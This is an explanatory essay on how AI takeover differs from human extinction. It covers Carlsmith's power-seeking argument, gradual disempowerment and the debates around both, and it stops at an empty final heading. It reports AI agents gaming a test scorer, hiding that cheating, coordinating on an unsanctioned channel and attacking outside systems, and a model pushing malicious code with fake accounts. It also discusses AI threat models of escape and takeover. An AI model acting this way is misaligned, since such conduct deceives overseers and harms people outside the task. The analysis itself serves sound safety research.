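# AI takeover and human extinction: how the two threats differ

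## What the two threats are

AI takeover and human extinction dominate warnings about superintelligence, meaning an AI system, or a group of them, far more capable than humans at nearly all thinking, planning and technical work. In an AI takeover, AI systems whose aims conflict with what their developers intended seize effectively all power over civilisation. In human extinction, no humans remain alive. A takeover might lead to extinction, but either outcome can happen without the other, and the arguments for them differ. Writers often treat the two as one threat, as though an AI that took over would obviously kill everyone.

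The two threats differ in whether people would still be alive after a superintelligence gained all the power there is, and there is disagreement about how much that matters. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that it matters surprisingly little for what anyone should do today, because humans lose their power over the future whether extinction follows a takeover 10% or 90% of the time. A commenter on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) took nearly the opposite view, that most people care far more about whether they and their families get killed than about who ends up with the distant galaxies. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that many people say they have this preference but would drop it on reflection.

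Some of the oldest warnings about intelligent machines describe them ruling over people, in phrases that don't mention anyone dying. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) cites the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 imagined machines holding "supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", and the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1951 told the public to expect intelligent machines to "take control".

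### The terms

A superintelligence would outdo the best diplomats and biologists at their work, and most other people at theirs. An AI that beats people at only a few tasks is not superintelligent. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess from scratch. In less time than a professional needs for two games, it discovered strategic knowledge that had taken humans centuries to work out. It also learned Go, but it could not negotiate a treaty or design a vaccine.

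A misaligned AI is one whose aims conflict with what its developers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence survey produced with the help of more than 100 experts, gives a simple example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot rather than to the coin, and nothing in training had distinguished the two. The agent had no malice, and an AI that causes a catastrophe need not have any either, which is the starting premise of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026).

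Redwood Research counts an event as AI takeover only if the AIs go egregiously against their developer's intentions, no other human group controls them, and they seize effectively all the power of Earth-originating civilisation. Power that AIs acquire from humans through payment or trade does not count, provided the AIs largely keep their side of the deals. A system that copied itself across the internet, gathered money and followers, and ended up commanding every army would fit the definition. A dictator who conquered the world with an obedient AI would not, because a human would still be giving the orders.

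Human disempowerment is a broader concept. It means that humans lose meaningful influence over their own lives or over the course of civilisation. This can follow a seizure of power, or happen without one if people keep handing over decisions until they can no longer take them back. Ord's example is *With Folded Hands*, Jack Williamson's story of robots that protect people from harm so zealously that people are allowed to do almost nothing for themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that permanent disempowerment could coexist with material prosperity. They also caution that delegation alone is not disempowerment, as long as people keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. AI rule is the condition in which humans survive but AI systems hold the power to decide what happens to them.

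Definitions of human extinction differ in which outcomes they count. A plague that killed 99 of every 100 people would be by far the worst event in history, but it would not be extinction, because around 80 million people would survive. Sienicki and Sienicki define extinction biologically, as the death of the last living member of *Homo sapiens*, so a population that can no longer reproduce is not extinct yet. Redwood Research uses a more unusual definition. It counts as dead anyone whom an AI alters, without informed consent, into an extremely different person, but not anyone who freely agrees to have their brain scanned and run as software. The deaths must also result from the takeover and occur within 300 years of it. Under this definition, an AI that rewired every brain to approve of it would have caused extinction, even if billions of people were still physically alive. Two people may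 therefore give different odds of extinction even though they expect the same future.

### Loss of control

Official discussion mostly uses the term "loss of control", which is broader than takeover. Lawmakers and AI companies have their own definitions. Bengio and colleagues define it as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. This definition doesn't require an AI to seize power. A program that copied itself onto servers in forty countries, survived every attempt to remove it, and ran petty frauds to pay for its hosting would be out of control even though it governed nothing.

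Loss-of-control scenarios differ in severity, reach and speed. Bengio and colleagues group the two threats together, reporting that some experts take seriously the possibility that humanity ends up marginalised or extinct. Other experts find such catastrophes implausible, arguing that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour and stop it. Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. They trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

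These expectations correspond to three conditions that, in their account, would allow loss of control to happen:

- The systems have sufficient capabilities. They can evade oversight, carry out long plans, and stop people from taking countermeasures.
- They have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, either because somebody directs them to or because they are misaligned.
- The deployment environment gives them the opportunity. A system with broad access to cloud computing has openings that a customer service chatbot lacks.

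All three conditions concern control and leave open what the systems would do with people once they had it, so an expert could accept all three and still have no particular reason to expect extinction.

Bengio and colleagues also distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many important decisions that they gradually lose control. If a ministry's officials approve whatever the software recommends and could no longer do the work without it, the ministry has passively lost some control, even though nobody has attacked it.

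### Existential catastrophe

The concept of existential risk covers both threats. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as a danger that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* notes that Bostrom later narrowed the first half of this definition to *premature* extinction and the second to the loss of potential for *desirable* development. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord sorts such catastrophes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form.

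In the chapter that *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reprints, Ord writes that an AI takeover "needn't involve the extinction of humanity" and could still easily be an existential catastrophe. He reasons that humans today could choose among a wide variety of futures if enough of them wanted to, whereas chimpanzees and blackbirds cannot choose theirs. Permanent AI rule would take that choice away even though people would still be alive. Measured by what humanity might have become, this loss can be similar in size to the loss from extinction.

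Ord claims only that a takeover "could easily be" an existential catastrophe. He allows in the same chapter that, with luck, it might leave people with a good or decent outcome. AI rule counts as an existential catastrophe only when it is permanent and drastically worse than what humanity could otherwise have had.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* why the simplest definition of existential catastrophe, human extinction alone, is too narrow. People who study these risks worry just as much about a nuclear war that permanently reduces the survivors to subsistence, or a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. Greaves proposes defining an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature human extinction, or worse. This definition works only for people who think extinction is enormously bad, as Greaves acknowledges,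 and some philosophers do not think so.

The concept has two features that matter whenever somebody applies it to AI.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include a superintelligence built on Earth. If the superintelligence killed every human and survived, intelligent life from Earth would not have ended, so the event would have to qualify under the other half of the definition, as a loss of potential. Greaves argues that, from an impartial point of view, replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe if the successors are intelligent and sentient, and that even an AI without feelings might create great numbers of other beings with good lives. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord as saying that the focus on humanity is not supposed to exclude the value of "successors to Homo sapiens". Most people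 would call the killing of everyone alive a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, whether or not the killer had feelings, but the philosophers' sense of the word is about the long future.

The other feature is permanence. Extinction is permanent as soon as it happens, but the permanence of AI rule can only be predicted. Greaves imagines an observer shortly after a totalitarian takeover that looks set to last for ever. If the definition of an existential catastrophe depends on how things actually turn out, this observer cannot yet know whether one has occurred, since the regime might fall. Greaves still finds such a definition reasonable, but worries that it would count helping somebody across the road as an existential catastrophe if that unforeseeably led to a permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves suggests it may be more natural to define the term by expected value, meaning how much worse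 the event makes the future on average, with each possible future weighted by its probability. On that definition, a takeover that would very probably last and very probably go badly counts as an existential catastrophe immediately. The same reasoning applies to AI rule, and whether it counts would then depend on somebody's estimate of how likely humans are to regain control.

### Four outcomes

Two separate questions, whether humans keep control and whether humanity survives, give four combinations.

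| | Humanity survives | Humanity dies |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control | AI systems run laboratories and factories, and people can still correct them or switch them off. | A state at war uses an obedient AI to design a pathogen, and the pandemic kills everyone. |
| Humans lose control | AI systems govern the planet and keep people fed, housed and powerless. | A superintelligence indifferent to people expands its industry until Earth can no longer support them. |

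Extinction under human control is easily overlooked in discussions of takeover. In the pandemic example, the AI does what its users ask and everyone dies. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise point out that human misuse in general may begin with a system working exactly as intended. Neither better alignment with users' wishes nor a perfect defence against takeover would prevent this outcome.

The future could still be bad if humanity survives under human control. "Humans keep control" means only that no AI has taken it from them, and those humans could be a dozen people with an AI-run police force. Under Greaves's permanent totalitarian regime, humanity survives and humans keep control, but this may well be an existential catastrophe.

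Takeover with survival covers a still wider range of outcomes. It includes the well-kept population in the table, but also a world in which the takeover killed seven billion people and left the rest in a shelter, since extinction means that everyone dies. The claim that humanity would probably survive an AI takeover may therefore be little comfort.

### The two claims behind a warning of extinction by takeover

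The warning that AI will take over and kill everyone belongs in the bottom right of the table. To establish it, somebody has to show that AI gains control, and also that people then die. The probabilities multiply:

P(takeover and extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction | takeover)

The last term is the probability of extinction given that a takeover has happened. Take two people who both put the chance of takeover at 20%. One thinks extinction would follow half the time, and so should put the combined outcome at 10%. The other thinks it would follow one time in twenty, and should put it at 1%. They agree entirely about whether AI will seize power and differ tenfold on whether it will do so and kill everyone. (For the total risk of extinction from AI, each would have to add the cases without a takeover.)

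Evidence for the claim about control is not necessarily evidence for the claim about death. An experiment in which a model disables its monitoring bears on whether AI systems could escape human control, but gives little indication of what they would do with eight billion people afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for a separate argument for extinction. Humans live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances, so anyone predicting extinction must explain why intervention, adaptation and plain survival would all fail. Part of that explanation is easier if a superintelligence has taken over, because intervention has already failed and scattered survivors could hardly hide from an opponent that holds all the power. Whether they lived would then depend mainly on what the AI was trying to do.

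Soares argues that an AI truly indifferent to people would kill them all, but grants that concluding everyone will probably die also requires showing that the AI would be indifferent. Redwood Research agrees that AIs with effectively all power and no motive to keep humans alive would end up killing them, probably as a by-product of expanding their industry. But it rejects the view that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, because an AI misaligned enough to seize power might still care slightly about people, and keeping them alive would take very little of its resources.

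## How an AI system could seize control

The usual argument that AI could take over has five steps. Some AI systems will pursue goals, and some of those goals will conflict with what people want. Power helps with almost any goal, so these systems will try to get it. They will be capable enough to win, and people will fail to correct them in time. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith worked this argument out in detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, and put a probability on each of six premises.

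### From goals to power

Here, a system pursues a goal if it makes plans using a model of the world and then carries them out. Someone who wants to go to New York, for example, books a flight, checks the departure time and gets up early to pack. Carlsmith calls this agentic planning. He also requires strategic awareness, which means that the system's model of the world is reasonably accurate about what gaining and keeping power would achieve. Neither property requires consciousness, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that only a conscious AI could be a threat. Developers have a reason to build systems that plan, since these can do more useful work. The philosopher Adam Bales adds in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that goal-directed behaviour might also emerge from training without anybody designing it.

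The system's goals may then differ from the ones its developers intended. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a stock is incompetent, whereas a misaligned system is more like an employee who steals from the company. Developers can create a misaligned system by rewarding something that only approximates what they want. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) mentions a system that was meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its developers rewarded it for how high the top of the red brick was, so it learned to stand the red brick on end and let go. Fixing a system's behaviour doesn't necessarily fix its goal. Carlsmith points out that penalising a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies its trainers can detect.

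Most misaligned behaviour is no threat to humanity. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity only to town A, although its designers wanted it to supply town B too. This could badly harm town B, but the system isn't trying to gain anything. It would be far more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted engineers trying to disconnect it. A system that resisted would be actively opposing efforts to stop the harm, whereas radioactive contamination is only hard to clean up.

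Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that a system with almost any goal would have reasons to behave like this. An AI whose only goal was to design better batteries could not do so if somebody switched it off, and it would get further with more money and computers. Following Bostrom, Carlsmith lists five aims that help with most goals: continuing to exist, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. He gives a rudimentary example from OpenAI, which trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding and finding, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. Carlsmith admits that it isn't clear how much the AIs planned this.

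Thorstad thinks the argument fails at this step. He grants that power would be useful to many AIs, just as money is useful to him. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for takeover requires that many AIs would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. This is a much stronger claim than that power is useful, or even that AIs will want some. It also doesn't follow from misalignment alone, since an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove mathematically that agents with most goals would tend to keep their options open. Thorstad argues that proofs of this kind also fail to show that AIs would pursue power to such a catastrophic degree.

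Thorstad also doubts that training will go wrong badly enough to lead to a takeover. One well-known agent learned to collect keys when its developers wanted it to open chests, but it was a very simple system. Any current language model can explain why hoarding the keys would be a mistake. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

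The bank robbery comparison works only if AIs have something like Thorstad's scruples, and people who worry about misalignment doubt that training reliably produces them. Carlsmith allows that developers might remove a system's willingness to harm people directly but leave it prone to seek power in milder ways.

### Winning, and failing to stop it

Carlsmith stresses that an AI seeking power would find it hard to get. Its success would depend on its abilities and the strength of the opposition. An AI that outperforms the best individual workers might still lose to the best human organisations, particularly if those have well-behaved AIs of their own. It could try to obtain money, computing power, automated factories and political influence, and it could pay or persuade people to work for it. But chip factories cost billions of dollars, experiments take time, and large installations are hard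 to hide.

A decisive advantage is a lead so large that its holder could overpower everyone else, even if they all joined forces. An AI might gain one if AI progress suddenly accelerated, for instance because AIs had begun to improve AI, and left a single system far ahead of every rival. That system would then not need to bargain with anyone. Discussions of AI takeover often assume a world dominated by one agent, which Bostrom calls a unipolar scenario.

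Carlsmith thinks an AI takeover doesn't require a single dominant system. In a multipolar scenario, many AI systems of similar ability compete and cooperate, and none of them rules. Humans could still end up with no say, just as chimpanzees have none today even though no single person or institution runs the world. Carlsmith considers the human position tenuous once nearly all the most capable systems seek power in unintended ways and also drive most scientific, technological and economic growth. Whether one AI or many hold power would still matter a great deal to the people living under them, because a single dominant AI would decide their fate according to one set of goals, while people living among many AIs might find allies or get caught in the fighting.

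The last step is the failure to correct these systems in time. Correction is sometimes easy, as when a laboratory notices that an AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It is much harder if the AI has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave in ways that people notice, and calls these episodes warning shots. He thinks they should worry people a lot but may not be enough. Developers might suppress the behaviour without changing the goal behind it, and some would carry on anyway for profit or military advantage. Climate change is a similar case, since governments have still not solved it even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

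Some precedents are more encouraging. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build far less nuclear power than they might have, and societies have refrained from cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons. A frightening enough AI incident could lead to bans that seem out of the question today. Carlsmith therefore doesn't treat success as certain, even for AIs that seek power on a large scale.

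### The argument in numbers

Carlsmith estimated how likely each premise is to come true by 2070, given that all the earlier ones do. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand the uses of power, and beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power. | 65% | 65% |
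| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
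| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He gave the lowest probabilities to the third and fifth premises. On the third, he was unsure how often a system that would seek power after deployment could look safe enough to deploy, since ordinary testing should reveal many problems first. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. AI systems that caused that much damage would put the world in serious trouble, but people might still bring them under control before humanity lost power altogether.

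The first two premises are easier to accept now than they were in 2021. Treating them as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other numbers gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. The remaining disagreement would be about alignment and correction.

Carlsmith describes his figures as unstable. He warns that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so dividing an argument into more premises tends to lower the final number. He also says that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it, which may raise his estimates. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it is hard to be extremely confident either that this risk is large or that it doesn't exist.

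### The conclusion is disempowerment

None of the six premises requires anyone to die. The fifth is about people permanently losing power, and the sixth is about how bad that would be. The 5.4% estimate therefore includes takeovers that kill everyone and takeovers that kill no one. Carlsmith mentions extinction as one means by which an AI might defeat humanity, but notes that an AI could also gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services.

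The philosopher Leonard Dung reaches a similar conclusion from four premises in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024). The first is that by 2100 it will be practically possible to build AI that can disempower humanity. The second is that if such AI can be built, somebody will build it, because of competition and the difficulty of coordinating. The third is that some of this AI will be misaligned, since alignment looks like a hard technical problem and many groups may build powerful AI. The fourth is that the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, because doing so is useful for a large range of misaligned goals. Dung adds that an AI able to disempower humanity will succeed if it tries.

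Dung states the conclusion as the "permanent disempowerment of humanity, e.g. human extinction". Extinction is an example of disempowerment because it would end all human influence, but nothing in the four premises makes it more likely than any other form. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) similarly counts an AI takeover as a catastrophe if it causes humanity to lose its control over its future, its capacity to lead flourishing lives, or its existence.

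Bales questions an earlier step in the argument, the inference that humans will lose power if AI systems gain it. A basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't disempower them if they agree to the training and benefit from it. Bales distinguishes three things that powerful AI systems might do to people. They might dominate people by controlling what they do without any legitimate right. They might incapacitate people, so that they can no longer get food and shelter, form friendships or build a good life. Or they might disenfranchise people as a species, so that humans no longer influence where civilisation goes. The most radical forms of disempowerment would require AIs to have extreme power, and Bales considers the case for expecting that speculative. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

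Bales does see a connection between disenfranchisement and extinction. At present, people who care whether humanity survives make many of the decisions that affect its survival. If AIs that don't care made those decisions, extinction would become more likely, though not inevitable.

### Conquest or compromise

The main objection to the takeover argument is that it only works if power shifts suddenly. An AI that went overnight from doing as it was told to outmatching the whole world would have no reason to compromise. If AI abilities grow gradually, there will be a period, perhaps a long one, in which every AI has to deal with humans and other AIs that it cannot beat. Trying to conquer the world would then be very risky, and trade would take fewer resources. AIs that were much better than people at most kinds of work could become enormously rich by selling their labour. They would gain little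 by attacking humans, who would be too weak to threaten them.

AIs would also have their own reasons to want stable laws. If a society seized the savings of everyone over 80, younger people would wonder whether they were next. Each generation of AIs will eventually face newer and better ones, so it has a similar interest in rules that protect whoever has fallen behind. Humans could live under those rules rather like pensioners, on income from property and from arrangements they made while they were still in charge.

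One reply is that a misaligned AI would obey the law while it was weak, whether or not it meant to continue. Carlsmith similarly argues that an AI with long-term goals might behave well for years after deployment because seizing power wasn't yet worth the risk of getting caught. AIs could also uphold property rights among themselves but exclude humans, as many human societies have excluded weaker groups. Carlsmith doubts that a settlement between humans and AIs they could no longer correct would last, since those AIs would continue to have reasons and opportunities to increase their power.

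This reply works only if AIs with different goals would trust one another enough to act together against humans, which isn't obvious. But the objection holds only while conquest is hard enough to give AIs a reason to compromise, and conquest would get easier as they took over more of the economy and the armed forces. After that, human safety would depend on whether the AIs still needed the rules that protected people, or cared about people at all.

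The objection is also stronger against conquest than against disempowerment. If AIs obeyed every law and still ended up with nearly all the world's wealth, this would not be a takeover under Redwood Research's definition, because the AIs would have paid for what they had. But humans could still have lost most of their influence, through a process called gradual disempowerment.

### The incidents of July 2026

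Two incidents in July 2026, both during tests of hacking ability, showed that current AI agents may break rules when doing so would help them with a task.

The larger one involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, summarised the findings in a post of the same title. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. To gather information for the others,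 some deliberately ended their own attempts. They also tried to hide their cheating, but Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The other incident happened while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, that Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, and that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. An earlier AISI report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action by AI agents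 in 122 attempts at two challenges.

Both incidents fit the idea that agents will seek access and resources nobody offered them if these would help them achieve a goal. In the OpenAI incident, hundreds of agents also coordinated, and some gave up their own chance of success for the group. Bales treats the ability to coordinate as a condition for AIs seizing power. However, most of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model, so the incident is weak evidence about whether AIs with different goals would cooperate.

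AISI's follow-up experiments weaken one of Thorstad's points. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone tumours showed that it could explain what was wrong with the plan, but a model that can do this may still carry out the plan.

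Neither incident came close to a takeover. The agents were trying to complete a task or get a good score, and these findings show no sign that they were trying to gain lasting power over anyone. Anthropic, reviewing cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models, likewise described a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task". In June, before the incidents, METR (2026) reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, but that it knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The July incidents were bigger than earlier ones, but the motives seem much the same. For the OpenAI agents, this judgement rests on a single week, 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents continued to compromise the company's own systems after that, and the investigation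 did not cover this later activity.

In Carlsmith's terms, these episodes were warning shots, and they did far less than the trillion dollars of damage in his fourth premise. He expects such episodes to become rarer as AI systems get better at predicting what people will notice, even if the systems are no better aligned. A year with few or no such episodes after 2026 would therefore be only weak evidence that developers had solved the problem.

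## How control could pass without a seizure

AI systems could end up running the world without defeating anyone. In gradual disempowerment, companies and governments replace people with AI in one job or decision after another, until people have little influence left. In a handover, people deliberately give AI systems authority, usually because they expect them to make better decisions. Neither requires an AI to defy its developers, so neither is necessarily a takeover by Redwood Research's definition.

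### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do mainly because these institutions cannot run without people. People also steer them on purpose when they vote, go on strike or boycott a company, but the paper treats this as less important. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and around 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. Someone who wants a cup of coffee can get one because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn money, whether or not they care about her, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too.

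States depend on people in a similar way. Governments need educated workers and willing soldiers, which is part of why they built schools and extended political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Cultures need people to pass them on, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI could take over that other work too. A company could then thrive without employing anyone, and a government could raise revenue and defend its borders without its citizens' help. AI systems could also keep a harmful idea in circulation after it had ruined every human who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues point to Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as a small early example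 of machines transmitting culture. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing ended up in training data, and models from other companies adopted the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

In this account, people could lose their influence over society as a whole even if every AI system did what its owner asked and none schemed or sought power.

### A state that lives off AI companies

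A hypothetical country raises 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages and household spending. Its firms start replacing staff with AI because competitors that have already done so are cheaper and faster. Wages fall, and so does the revenue from taxing them. The government responds sensibly by taxing the AI companies and paying every household an income. Twenty years later, six companies supply 80% of the government's revenue, and most households live on the payment.

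Nobody has lost the vote, and most people may be richer than before. But the government no longer loses money when workers are ill or badly taught. It does lose money if one of the six companies moves abroad, so it listens more to a company that wants a reservoir to cool its data centres than to the farmers downstream. A general strike, which would once have emptied the treasury, would now barely affect it. If people protest in the streets instead, the government can send automated police, which, unlike human officers, have no relatives in the crowd to make them hesitate.

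Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of remedy as shifting a burden. The household payment dealt with the loss of wages by making people depend on the state just as the state was ceasing to need them. It also gave the state a new way to pressure its citizens, by threatening their income.

The closest existing cases are rentier states, which live on revenue from oil or other resources. Their governments need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens that AI models process, makes the same comparison, but it describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent oil money on subsidies and public jobs. They are better examples because their citizens have received much of the money but have little say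 in government. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes its workers heavily.

*Position* proposes that governments tax AI early, while they still have an incentive to look after workers. The tax would help replace lost incomes, but it would also make the state depend on AI revenue, as in the imaginary country.

### Why no step looks like the moment to stop

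Almost every step toward handing control to AI benefits whoever takes it. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a government may fear that the same caution would put it behind a rival state. The first losses may also look like ordinary competition rather than a turning point in history. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. An accountant, for example, would first lose her job to another accountant who uses AI.

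Expectations speed the process up. If students think AI will soon do radiology, fewer of them train as radiologists, and hospitals then need the AI. Loss of human control in one institution also spreads to others. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes, and AI companies could use theirs to win laws that make them even richer. Attempts to use one institution to protect another can backfire. If a state polices AI-made culture to protect its citizens, it gains power over what they read. Giving citizens more direct power over the state makes it more exposed to whatever AI-made culture persuades them to want.

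Prosperity could hide this loss of control for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have a shrinking share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. People would have the clearest reason to revolt under absolute disempowerment, but by then they would have lost most of their means of doing so.

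Cultural losses may be the hardest to notice. People know when they lose a job, but they may not notice that their tastes and values have drifted, because they now want different things. *Memetic Capture* (2026) concludes that we cannot rely on elections, boycotts and public consultations to protect against this, because these only work if people recognise what they have lost. This seems too strong, because people would probably notice some of the drift. Parents who campaign against social media, for example, have noticed a cultural change and object to it.

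### Could people correct the drift?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that people could respond to a slow loss of control as it unfolded, whereas by the time an AI takeover is apparent, it may be too late to resist. Gradual disempowerment would give people years to study what was going wrong, with capable AI to help them, and if everybody were losing out, everybody would want to fix it.

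Davidson also doubts that everybody would lose out. Wages may vanish, but people will still own shares and land, and if AIs earn nothing, all income will go to the owners. If AIs earn wages, competition may push them down to the cost of the computers the AIs run on, and governments could tax anything left over. Davidson expects wealth and power to become concentrated among a few people. He guesses that well-aligned AI disempowering all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

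Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Another commenter, answering on his behalf, added that a pensioner who loses his pension may starve, unlike a worker who loses her savings but can still earn. Kulveit and colleagues also cite English landowners, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

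Kulveit also doubts that the people formally in charge would keep real power. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has hardly any say in it. An AI working faithfully for a ministry might likewise serve the institution rather than the minister. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose power quietly and gradually. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent takeover in some countries that frightens the rest into giving way.

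It is still puzzling why the few dozen people who Davidson thinks control the leading states and AI companies would let themselves be sidelined, especially if they had truthful AI advisers. They might agree to it. A leader could accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting the AI do as it pleases afterward, and rivals who wanted a better bargain might have to take the same one to keep up. Leaders might also ignore good advice, as they do today. Davidson sketches his own scenario, in which hundreds of officials and executives fail to coordinate because they have adopted ideologies that make their actions look good, and because their AI products play down the long-term risk. He found this more convincing than he expected, but still thinks such large changes are unlikely.

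The argument that most people would lose influence is therefore considerably stronger than the argument that everyone would. If a few hundred owners kept real power, the result would be an oligarchy rather than AI rule, though the rest of humanity might be no better off.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks such accounts portray people as far too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he points out that the feedback loops in Kulveit's scenario only make things worse, whereas real societies push back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so the same drift might not happen everywhere.

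Resistance already has plenty of hostility to draw on. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a survey in which 57% of Americans opposed the construction of a data centre in their community. However, the textile workers didn't stop the looms, and the screenwriters had bargaining power because studios still needed their scripts. Resistance is most likely to succeed early, while institutions still need the people resisting.

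*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, answers worries about disempowerment by arguing that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Citizens of the imaginary country keep this power too, but they might hesitate to use it against six companies that fund their income.

### Handing over control on purpose

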